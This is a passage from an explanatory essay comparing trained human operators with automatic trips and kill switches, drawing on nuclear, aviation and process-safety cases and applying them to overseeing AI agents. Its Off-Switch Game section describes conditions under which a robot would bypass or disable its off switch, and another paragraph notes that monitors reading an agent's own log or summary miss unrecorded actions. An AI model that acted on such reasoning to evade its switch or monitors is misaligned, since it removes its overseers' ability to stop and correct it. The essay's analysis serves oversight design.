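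Invented numbers show how much such context can matter. If the chance of a real attack on a given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000, an alarm would be real about one time in a hundred. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while most false alarms looked that small, the chance that a five-missile alarm was real would fall to about one in 10,000. A trip wired to the satellites would have responded to the alarm without using this context.

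Petrov's success shows that a person can bring in evidence that the instrument lacks, but not how often people do. An officer who judged such alarms correctly only half the time would have had an even chance of reaching the same outcome, and one who dismissed every alarm, real or not, would also have been right that night. Petrov himself put the odds at 50-50 in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later.

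He also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. His colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the case supports choosing people who will question a machine and counts against training that mainly teaches obedience.

Analysts disagree about how close the world came to war. Podvig (2025) describes in *False alarms and incidents* how Moscow kept tight central control of its nuclear weapons. Petrov could not have launched anything, and there is a good case that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions on their territory before retaliating. Chatham House, the British think tank, takes the danger more seriously, because an alarm could have led to a preliminary command readying the system for a launch order.

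Petrov's treatment after the incident compares badly with the carrier's rule. RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely and praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He said the warning system's faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. An officer who watched that happen would have learned to keep quiet about the next fault.

### United 232

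On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was flying over Iowa with 296 people aboard when its tail engine burst. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which moved every control surface on the DC-10. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought a triple failure so unlikely that they had no procedure for it.

Captain Alfred Haynes and his crew found that they could roughly turn the plane by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other. Changing the thrust on both gave them some control over its climb and descent. Dennis Fitch, a United instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. About 44 minutes after the explosion they reached the airport at Sioux City, too fast and sinking too quickly. The plane broke apart on landing, and 112 people died and 184 survived.

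This case is stronger than Petrov's because it is clear what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. The designers had not provided for this failure, no trip or kill switch could have helped a plane in the air, and skilled people worked out within minutes a new way to fly it. NTSB investigators credited United's teamwork training, which had encouraged captains to use everyone's knowledge.

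In the same investigation, other pilots tried the landing in a simulator, and the board concluded that airlines could not usefully train for it because too much depended on chance. The crew were also lucky to have daylight, good weather and Fitch on board. In 1985 the crew of Japan Airlines Flight 123 also lost all their hydraulics, along with much of the tail fin. They steered with the engines for about half an hour before the plane hit a mountain and 520 people died. They showed skill too, but far fewer people cite them as an example of it.

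United's inspectors, who were also trained, had missed the original fault, a fatigue crack in the engine's fan disk. The crew then dealt with a failure that nobody had foreseen. Once the crash had revealed the problem, the manufacturer added a valve that closes when hydraulic fluid drains away, which would preserve some control after similar damage.

### Looking only at the successes

The Berkeley group chose organisations with excellent records and described their practices. Without a comparison group of failures, nobody can tell which practices made them safe. Organisations that had bad accidents may also have drilled and cross-checked. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, retells an army story about an inspector who asked the purpose of one step in a gun drill. Nobody knew until a First World War veteran explained that the step was left over from when a man had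 to hold the horses. High-reliability organisations probably also have steps that no longer serve a purpose, and a visitor could easily copy them.

The researchers also looked at parts of organisations. The *Enterprise*, whose crew set the arresting gear so reliably, ran onto a rock off San Diego in 1985. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that an overloaded exercise may have been partly to blame. In 2001 the nuclear submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two crew members had a duty to question the captain's actions, but neither did. The newsletter describes the submarine as going from high to low reliability within hours.

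That description points to a weakness in the theory. If an organisation is considered highly reliable until it has an accident, and is then said to have lapsed, no accident can be evidence against the theory. Defenders can fairly reply that the original researchers never claimed their cases were typical. They can also point to the carrier with the shortened preparation, where less training went with more visible risk, though this evidence comes from one ship and rests on the researchers' own impression.

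### Perrow and Sagan

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) raises a deeper objection. He argued that some systems combine interactive complexity, where parts interact in ways nobody expects, with tight coupling, where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. To run such a system safely, an organisation would have to let people on the spot improvise and also have everyone follow a central plan immediately. No organisation can fully do both, so a serious accident will come eventually, however good the staff.

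Three Mile Island was his main example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the panel suggested that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have. Another reading misled the four operators on duty, all trained men who had served in the nuclear navy, and they overrode the pumps by cutting back the flow. Part of the core then melted.

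Rickover declined to comment on the accident in detail, but stressed that naval reactors differed from such plants in design and operation. He also told Congress that his methods worked only as a whole. That is reasonable, but it makes his record a weaker guide for anyone who can't adopt all his methods.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly sided with Perrow. He found a string of near-accidents behind a seemingly excellent record. Safeguards sometimes created new dangers. The Air Force kept an armed bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar and set off a bomb, the accident would have looked like an attack. Sagan also found that units hid mistakes to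 protect themselves, so the organisation could not learn from them.

The carrier is a partial answer to Perrow because its crew combines the two styles. The ship has a steep hierarchy and fixed routines, yet during flight operations people argue across ranks and anyone can call a halt. Sagan's evidence about hidden mistakes is harder to answer. A carrier's errors happen in front of a dozen witnesses, but many hazardous organisations can conceal theirs, which leaves their staff free to report errors in theory but not in practice.

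### What it costs

Navy training is expensive. Operators train full-time for a year before joining a ship, a fifth of the enlisted students fail, and the Navy runs reactors for students to practise on. Each training reactor needed four crews to cover the day and night shifts. A company that wants one qualified person watching a system at all hours also needs at least four people, and more to cover holidays and retraining.

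Advocates can answer that devices are expensive too, as the railways found with positive train control, and that one avoided disaster pays for a lot of training. But a company has to pay for training every year, whereas it pays for most of a device once, and a long run without accidents makes training look easy to cut. The Navy made this kind of cut when it took two weeks from one carrier's preparation.

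### Companies and users who run AI agents

A company with its own AI agents could copy much of this without new technology. It could select overseers carefully, plant harmful commands among the real ones to see who catches them, and have two people check any irreversible action. It could let the most junior engineer on duty halt any agent without asking permission or being penalized. It could also report every near miss to one named person with the power to change the system.

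Knowledge is the harder condition to meet. Rickover's students learned their plant by following its pipes, and nobody can trace a large neural network that way. Engineers can learn from experience how an agent tends to behave, but that experience goes out of date because AI companies replace their models every few months. A naval officer needed a year of schooling and then several months to qualify on one ship, so an overseer on that schedule would still be training when the model was replaced.

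Rickover's operators also had a reactor that gave them time to think. An AI agent can send a thousand emails before anyone has read the first, so a company that relies on people to oversee it would have to slow the agent down or make its actions reversible.

Ordinary users meet almost none of the conditions. Nobody selected or drilled the office worker who clicks "approve", and no second person is listening. But users often have the knowledge that matters most for a particular decision. An accountant knows that the folder called "old" holds the only copy of last year's books, a fact that neither the agent nor its developer can see. The developer knows that this model tends to delete too much. On an aircraft carrier, two people with such different knowledge would be on the same communication circuit, and either could stop the work.

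## The case for combining the two in layers

Most process-safety and nuclear engineers use both trained people and shutdown controls, one behind the other, so that an accident happens only if every safeguard fails at once. The main argument for this is that even a second safeguard that fails one time in ten cuts the number of accidents to a tenth, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. That condition is hard to meet, and engineers spend much of their work checking whether it holds.

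### Who acts at which point

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, gives an example of how to divide the work between operators and automatic systems. A plant has two alarms, "High" and "High High". At "High", the plant is drifting but still within its normal range, and an operator can correct it. At "High High", it has left that range, and a safety system acts automatically.

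Speed is one reason to divide the work between automatic devices and operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide for its inspectors, sets the aim that a plant should not rely on an operator to start, adjust or disable a safety system within about 30 minutes of the first sign that the plant needs protection. People make fewer errors when they have more time, so designers use automatic devices for the first half-hour. Operators can still act in that time, but the plant has to be safe if they don't.

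Another reason is that some trouble doesn't show up on any one instrument, so people have to catch it.

The harm a needless shutdown can do is often another reason to rely on people. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, argues that an operator can be a very good safeguard because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary stop. Stopping can also cause damage. When a ship is pumping fuel ashore, a valve that closes suddenly can send a pressure surge back through the hose. The Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), tells designers to allow for this. Regulators and companies set up the group after an overfilled petrol tank caused an explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005.

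Kill switches serve as a backup to the trip in this scheme. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for shutdown systems in process plants. That edition, replaced in 2016, requires by default a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that does not depend on the trip's logic, so an operator can still close the valves if the logic fails.

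### Layer of protection analysis

To find out whether a plant has enough safeguards, engineers use layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it with Dow and other companies in the 1990s, according to Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. Chambers works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The method has four steps:

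1. Choose one accident, such as a petrol tank overflowing and the vapour exploding.
2. List the events that could start it, and estimate how many times a year each one happens.
3. For each event, multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails on demand, and by the probability of anything else the accident needs, such as a spark.
4. Add up the results and compare the total with a target. If it is too high, add a safeguard or improve one.

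The accident frequency is the sum of *fᵢ* × *cᵢ* × *PFDᵢ₁* × *PFDᵢ₂* × … over all starting events *i*. Here *fᵢ* is how often the event happens, *cᵢ* is the chance that the other conditions hold, and each *PFD* is one safeguard's probability of failure on demand.

PSLG counts a safeguard as a layer only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the danger. Auditable means that the plant can check that the safeguard still works. To be effective, a safeguard must detect the danger, determine the response and carry it out in time. An alarm alone is therefore not a layer, because someone has to respond to it.

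Suppose a dangerous upset happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. With only an operator who fails one time in ten, there would be 0.01 accidents a year. With only a trip that fails one time in a hundred, there would be 0.001. With both, if they fail independently, the rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001 accidents a year.

Now suppose the operator's gauge and the trip both rely on the same sensor, which fails with probability 0.005, and the failure figures above already include this. When the sensor works, the operator still fails about 9.5 percent of the time and the trip about 0.5 percent, so both fail together about 0.05 percent of the time. When the sensor fails, both fail. The combined probability is about 0.0055, which leaves 0.00055 accidents a year.

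| Safeguards | Accidents a year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator alone | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Trip alone | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Both, independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Both, sharing one sensor | 0.00055 | about 1,800 years |

Adding an independent operator to the trip cuts accidents by 90 percent, but adding one who relies on the trip's sensor cuts them by only 45 percent. Even if that operator never made a mistake, there would still be 0.0005 accidents a year, so more training would hardly help and buying a second sensor would help much more.

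### How much credit a device gets

Engineers grade automatic shutdown functions by safety integrity level. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies them to process plants. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, the bands are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
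| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The trip in the example, at 0.01, is on the border between levels 1 and 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures instead, which must be below one in 100,000 hours at level 1 and below one in 100 million hours at level 4.

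A level applies to the whole system from sensor to valve, so a system with an excellent computer and a poor valve gets a low level. Two independent systems can together meet a higher level than either meets alone. For example, a level 2 system and a level 1 system can together meet level 3. Under the standard, companies should avoid level 4 where they reasonably can, because keeping a system at that level for its whole life is so hard. A company that seems to need level 4 should consider making the process safer or adding other layers.

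Companies can claim much less risk reduction from the computer that runs the plant from day to day. Unless that computer itself meets the standard, a company may not claim that it cuts the risk by a factor of ten or more. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* still requires companies to test and maintain safeguards with these smaller claims, and to keep them separate from the ordinary controls where practicable.

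### How much credit an operator gets

An operator's response to an alarm is usually given a failure probability of 0.1, which PSLG treats as the lowest a company may assume without a formal assessment. To claim a lower one, a company has to show that the whole arrangement meets level 1, and its evidence has to include a specialist's estimate of how often people fail at each step of the response. PSLG also supports the view that nobody should claim level 2 or higher for any function that depends on an operator's response.

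Even the 0.1 has conditions:

- Someone is always there to respond and has enough time.
- The correct response is in the operating instructions, and operators practise it regularly.
- The alarm has high priority and clearly indicates the hazard, so that the operator can pick it out from many others.
- The alarm's sensor, and the valve or pump that the operator will use, are not the parts that have just failed, and no other layer depends on them.
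- In the simplest form of the analysis, the operator is not the person whose mistake caused the upset. Whatever made someone open the wrong valve, such as exhaustion, may still be affecting them when the alarm sounds.

Bridges, who runs a consultancy that advises plants on these matters, says the operator should need no more than half the time available before the accident becomes unavoidable. That half should be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant.

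Bridges also criticises companies that claim the 0.1 because they have a procedure and a training course. They wouldn't accept a valve without testing it, and he wants them to test people too. At a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response, drilling every operator on every alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills. Bridges thinks a company can test a sample instead. In his example calculation, the estimated failure probability is 0.079, not far below the 0.1 limit, for a response that an operator practises or performs twice a year under fairly ordinary conditions.

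The crew in Louisville would have earned no credit at all, since the plant had set no alarm at the pressure limit.

Bridges rules out any credit for diagnosing a new kind of fault. Advocates of trained operators would object, since this excludes what they value most. The crew of United 232 would have earned no credit in a layer of protection analysis, because nobody had written down or practised what they did. The exclusion is sensible for the calculation, because no company can use drills to show that its staff will cope with a fault nobody has imagined. But the analysis covers only the accidents that somebody thought to list, so it is a poor guide to the value of skilled operators in any other accident.

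### When the layers are not separate

Chambers works through an overflow like the one at Buncefield. A ship delivers petrol to a tank farm 50 times a year, and staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, or 0.25 times a year. The tank has three safeguards: a high-level alarm that a control-room operator answers, a second operator who checks the level separately, and an automatic trip at a higher level. Each is given a failure probability of 0.1. An explosion also needs still air, with a probability of 0.03, and ignition, with a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the 0.25 by all five probabilities gives six explosions in a million years from this cause.

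If the cause is instead a stuck level gauge, the alarm stays silent because it takes its reading from that gauge. It therefore doesn't count as a safeguard, which leaves only two. Chambers adds up five causes and gets about 22 explosions in a million years, against a target of one in ten million years. To meet the target, the site needs another safeguard with a failure probability of about 0.0046, which is level 2. An analyst who took the causes one at a time and met the requirement for the worst one would have chosen level 1. The figures are typical of studies Chambers has reviewed, but he doesn't recommend them for any real site.

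Even in this example, the two safeguards seem to share a valve. The second operator stops the flow by setting off the automatic trip, so a stuck valve would defeat both. Under PSLG's strictest rule, two layers that share a valve can't both get credit. Without one of those factors of ten, the total rises to about 220 in a million years, and the extra safeguard would have to meet level 3. A more detailed analysis might justify part of the credit, but the example shows how easily an expert can count the same equipment twice.

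Companies have made similar mistakes. After Buncefield, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined early studies by fuel storage firms. According to PSLG, the problems included optimistic figures for human error, counting operators' actions twice, and no allowance for a single fault that disables several pieces of equipment. All three make a plant look safer than it is. According to the JRC, the firm that installed and maintained the high-level switch at Buncefield did not understand that the switch's design made it unsuitable as an independent safeguard.

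Two people are often less independent than two devices. PSLG warns that operators may be reluctant to check a colleague's work, or may assume that an experienced colleague got it right. The first person may also take less care, knowing that someone else will check. If the first operator shuts the wrong valve and then tells the second which valve to look at, the second will correctly confirm that it is shut and miss the error. The carriers' arresting gear probably had its million-to-one record largely because the teams worked in separate compartments.

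Devices that run the same software can also share a fault. Engineers install several copies of a reactor protection channel so that one can fail without consequences, but NRC (2012) warns that a software error could disable all of them. The agency therefore looks for separation between lines of defence, and it was still revising its advice in *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

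An AI agent's log can be the shared sensor. If an automatic monitor and a human reviewer both rely on the log, both will miss any action it doesn't record. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary will likewise miss anything the summary leaves out. Giving the reviewer a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the server's own list of deleted files, would make the reviewer a much more independent layer.

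### Whether to stop first or check first

Layer of protection analysis counts accidents but not the losses from unnecessary shutdowns. Those losses largely determine whether a person should check an alert before the system stops. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company gets 1,000 alerts a year about a system, and 10 of them are real. A needless stop costs 5 units, and a missed danger costs 1,000. A device that stops the system at every alert catches all 10 dangers but also makes 990 needless stops, which cost 4,950 units.

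Suppose instead that a person reviews each alert first. The reviewer clears 95 percent of the false alerts, so 49.5 needless stops remain, at a cost of 247.5. The reviewer also misses one real danger, which costs 1,000. The total is 1,247.5, about a quarter of the cost of always stopping.

But the system keeps running during the review, so damage builds up in the nine real cases that the reviewer catches until the system is stopped. If a review takes 30 minutes and the damage runs at *d* units a minute, this adds 9 × 30 × *d*, or 270*d*. The two policies are equal when 270*d* matches the 3,702.5 units that review otherwise saves, which happens when *d* is about 13.7. Above that rate, the company should stop the system before reviewing. If it could cut the review to five minutes, the break-even rate would rise to about 82 units a minute.

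The number of false alerts matters just as much. Having a person review a false alert saves the company 4.75 units on average, and the missed danger costs 1,000. With fewer than about 210 false alerts a year, review loses money even if no damage occurs during it. Human review is therefore worthwhile when harm is slow and there are many false alerts. When harm is fast or most alerts are real, a device should stop the system and people should investigate afterwards.

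The calculations leave out the reviewer's pay. They also assume that a reviewer who sees 99 false alerts for every real one will still catch nine out of ten dangers, which is a lot to expect.

Some systems can use both an automatic device and a human reviewer. Suppose a device pauses the system at every alert, at a loss of 1 unit each time, and a person then decides whether to stop it. The pauses add up to a loss of 1,000 units, and the reviewer's errors add 1,247.5, as before. The total is 2,247.5 however fast the damage would have run, which is less than the loss from review without a pause once damage exceeds about 3.7 units a minute. An AI agent waiting for approval to delete a file can often pause with this little loss, but an aircraft or a reaction that makes its own heat can't pause at all.

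### The off-switch game

These calculations all assume that the device works equally well however good or bad the operator is. That may not hold for an AI system that can interfere with its own switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a system would have reason to leave the switch alone.

Their model has one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can take a particular action without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

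If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision. The human will block the action only if it is harmful, and the robot's own goal is to avoid harm. If the robot is unsure whether the action is harmful, waiting is strictly better than the other options.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens when the human makes mistakes. The robot believes its action has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting immediately is worth 8 on average, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9. If the human is wrong 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8.5, so the robot should still wait. If the human is wrong 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 7, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The break-even point is a human error rate of 10 percent, the same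 as the robot's own chance of being wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

π is the probability that the human allows the action, given its true value, and E[π′] measures how strongly that decision tracks the value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if Δ is positive. The first term of Δ is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human's decisions become more random. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off by chance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and *The Partially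 Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to players who can't see everything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, and a car that ignored one would be serving the child's interests. An overseer who approves or refuses at random would give a machine much the same reason to ignore the switch. In this model, the kill switch layer therefore depends on the operator's judgement. A company that lets its overseers' skills decline gets worse decisions about when to stop the machine and weakens the machine's reason to leave the switch working.

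The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could learn this in another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. The result also applies only to a machine that aims at the human's good. A machine with some other goal would not have this reason to wait, however good its overseers' judgment.

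## How reliable operators are when time is short

Process engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. The real rate varies greatly with how much time the operator has and what the instruments show. Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to estimate it, in a field called human reliability analysis. An analyst breaks a task into steps, estimates how likely people are to fail at each, and combines the estimates into one human error probability.

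### THERP: a curve for diagnosis

Most later methods descend from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories set it out in 1983 in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. For actions such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, the analyst looks up a basic error probability in a table and raises it for conditions such as stress or inexperience. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and adds the results.

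THERP also accounts for how people influence each other. Suppose an operator and a colleague who is watching each have a 2 percent chance of missing a step. If they were independent, both would miss it 4 times in 10,000. If the colleague tends to rely on the operator, which THERP calls high dependence, the colleague's chance of missing the step after the operator misses it rises to (1 + 0.02)/2, or 51 percent. Both then miss it about once in 100 times, so the second person only halves the errors.

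Diagnosis gets separate treatment, because the chance of working out what is wrong depends mainly on time. The clock starts when a pattern of alarms makes it obvious that something has happened. Swain and Guttmann give two sets of figures for the chance that the control-room crew has still not reached the right diagnosis:

| Minutes since the first clear alarm | Screening value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|
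| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The screening values are deliberately pessimistic. Analysts use them first to discard accidents that would hardly matter even with a slow crew, then apply the nominal values to the rest. From 20 minutes on, the two columns differ by a factor of ten, so anyone quoting a THERP figure has to specify which column it comes from.

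In both columns, the crew's probability of failure in the first minute is 100%. The nominal values are for a single fault. If a second fault begins at about the same time, its curve is shifted ten minutes later, so the crew's probability of failure on that fault is 100% at 10 minutes and 10% at 20.

These figures are expert judgement, since reactors have had too few accidents for anyone to measure them. Swain and Guttmann put wide margins on them, so the nominal 0.1 at ten minutes could be anything from 0.01 to 1.

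Simulator experiments later gave the time curve some support. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the American power industry, timed crews from six nuclear plants and collected more than a thousand response times. The researchers found that response times spread out in a skewed pattern, with a long tail of slow crews, and fitted this formula:

P = 1 − Φ( ln(*t* / *t*½) / σ )

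P is the chance that a crew has not responded by the deadline, and *t* is the time left for deciding once the time needed to carry out the action is subtracted. The median crew responds in time *t*½, σ measures how much response times vary between crews, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For simple alarm responses at pressurised-water reactors, σ averaged 0.57. With that value, if the median crew needs five minutes, about 11 percent of crews will not have responded after ten minutes, and fewer than 1 percent after twenty.

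Doubling the time available cuts failures by much more than half. But the formula counts only slow responses as failures, so a crew that quickly does the wrong thing counts as a success.

### SPAR-H: base rates and multipliers

The NRC published a simpler method, SPAR-H, in 2005. It starts from a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, such as pressing a button. The analyst multiplies these by eight factors, including time, stress, training, procedures and the quality of the displays. For a diagnosis at a running reactor, the multipliers for time and stress are:

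| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Failure is certain |
| Barely enough time, at most two-thirds of what people normally need | 10 |
| Normal time | 1 |
| Extra time, up to twice the normal amount and more than 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| Ample time, over twice the normal amount and more than 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Normal stress | 1 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |

If an operator under high stress has barely enough time to recognise that a reactor is overheating, and everything else is normal, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 0.2. This is the base rate of 0.01, multiplied by 10 for the short time and by 2 for the stress. Once the operator has the diagnosis, there is enough time to press the button, so the chance of failing at that step is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. The total chance of failure is about 0.2, nearly all of it from the diagnosis. With extra time, the chance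 of a failed diagnosis falls to 0.002.

When three or more factors make failure more likely, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses a correction. If *N* is the base rate and *M* is the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is *NM* / (*N*(*M* − 1) + 1). A missing or misleading display has a multiplier of 50. Adding it to the example raises *M* to 1,000 and the chance of a failed diagnosis to 0.91.

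Most of SPAR-H's multipliers go back to THERP. When the two methods agree, therefore, it is weak evidence that either is right.

### How the estimates compare with real crews

The largest comparison, *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995), covers operators' actions rather than their diagnoses. It used records of the simulator exams that licensed American reactor operators have to pass. Examiners graded individual operators on 4,071 critical tasks, and the operators failed 45, or about 1.1 percent.

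The researchers had hoped to work out failure rates for different kinds of task, but 45 failures were too few to divide up. Instead, experienced examiners used ASEP, Swain's simplified version of THERP, to estimate error probabilities for a random sample of 162 tasks and for all 45 failures. On average, the estimates were about twice the observed rate. They were close to it for the tasks rated easiest and far too high for those rated hardest. The estimates also rose with the true failure rates, so examiners could use the method to tell harder tasks from easier ones.

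That is a respectable result for a method built on judgement, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, partly because someone taking a simulator exam knows that something is about to go wrong. Gore and colleagues tested only the part of ASEP that applies after someone has made the diagnosis. They looked at individuals, whose crewmates might have caught the mistake, and had little information about each plant's controls and procedures. They also declined to draw any conclusion about how operators perform in real accidents.

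In the International HRA Empirical Study, the Halden reactor project in Norway tested how fourteen crews from one nuclear plant handled a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. In the basic version, one crew failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in the 20 minutes allowed. In a harder version, a steam pipe broke first and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. Seven crews failed that version, even with 25 minutes.

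At the end of the harder version, a relief valve stayed partly open. The panel showed the valve as open to seven crews, and all of them ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. It showed the valve as closed to the other seven, and all of them failed to do so. If the display had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the second group would have been 1 in 3,432.

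About a dozen teams of analysts had predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. They identified the difficult tasks fairly well but were much worse at estimating how difficult those tasks were. Their estimates of error probability for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several methods underestimated the chance of error on the hardest tasks. In a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, different teams applied the same method to the same events and still disagreed considerably. When an analysis gives a human error probability of 0.02, the true value may therefore be around one in fifty, or perhaps one in five.

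### No credit for the first half-hour

Nuclear designers deal with this uncertainty by not relying on operators early in an accident. The 30-minute aim of Britain's ONR, described in the previous section, is one example. Under the European Utility Requirements, a specification shared by European power companies, designs should not rely on operators' actions in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or on actions elsewhere in the plant for the first hour. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action.

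The NRC is more flexible when a company wants to use operators as a backup to digital protection. The company must compare the time the crew needs with the time available, show a margin between them, and confirm the result in simulator trials.

After 30 minutes, the chance of a failed diagnosis falls to one in a thousand on the nominal THERP curve and one in a hundred on the screening curve. Both are much lower than in the first ten minutes. But the rule protects a plant only from operators who do too little. It doesn't stop them from doing something harmful, as happened at Three Mile Island.

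### Three Mile Island

The accident began shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reconstructed it that October. Counting from the start, the main events were:

- 0 seconds: Pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down.
- 3 seconds: Pressure in the reactor rises and a relief valve opens, as designed.
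- 8 seconds: The reactor trips automatically, which stops the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat.
- 13 seconds: Pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open.
- 2 minutes: Emergency pumps start automatically and force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor.
- 4½ minutes: An operator turns off one of these pumps and cuts the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.
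- 8 minutes: An operator finds that the valves for the backup water supply to the steam generators are closed, and opens them.
- 73 to 100 minutes: The crew turns off the four main cooling pumps, which are shaking because there is steam in the water.
- 142 minutes: A supervisor arriving for the next shift suggests closing a backup valve, which finally stops the leak.

By then the top of the core had been out of the water and had started to break up. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running.

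The crew cut the flow because the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, was rising. Their training had taught them never to let that tank fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Normally a high level there meant plenty of water in the reactor. But with the relief valve at the top of the tank stuck open, water was rising into the tank and escaping while the reactor ran low on water. No gauge showed the level in the reactor, and the light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones from the rest.

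Falling pressure and a hot pipe beyond the relief valve should have suggested a leak. But the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident, so the crew had grown used to high temperatures there.

On the nominal THERP curve, the chance that a crew is still wrong after an hour is one in 10,000, but this crew was wrong for more than two hours. More time helped very little while the same people kept looking at the same misleading panel, and a newcomer found the leak.

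Another crew had already made the same mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor wasn't damaged because it was running at only 9 percent power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos urging the company to give operators clearer instructions, but these instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened there 13 months later.

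### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were flying. This account follows the July 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

At 2:10:05 a.m., the autopilot disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The plane was flying normally at 35,000 feet. The pilots could have kept the nose and engine power about where they were and waited, because valid speed readings came back within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed steeply towards 38,000 feet and lost speed.

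The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the plane was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Nobody in the cockpit ever said that the plane had stalled. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and everyone aboard died.

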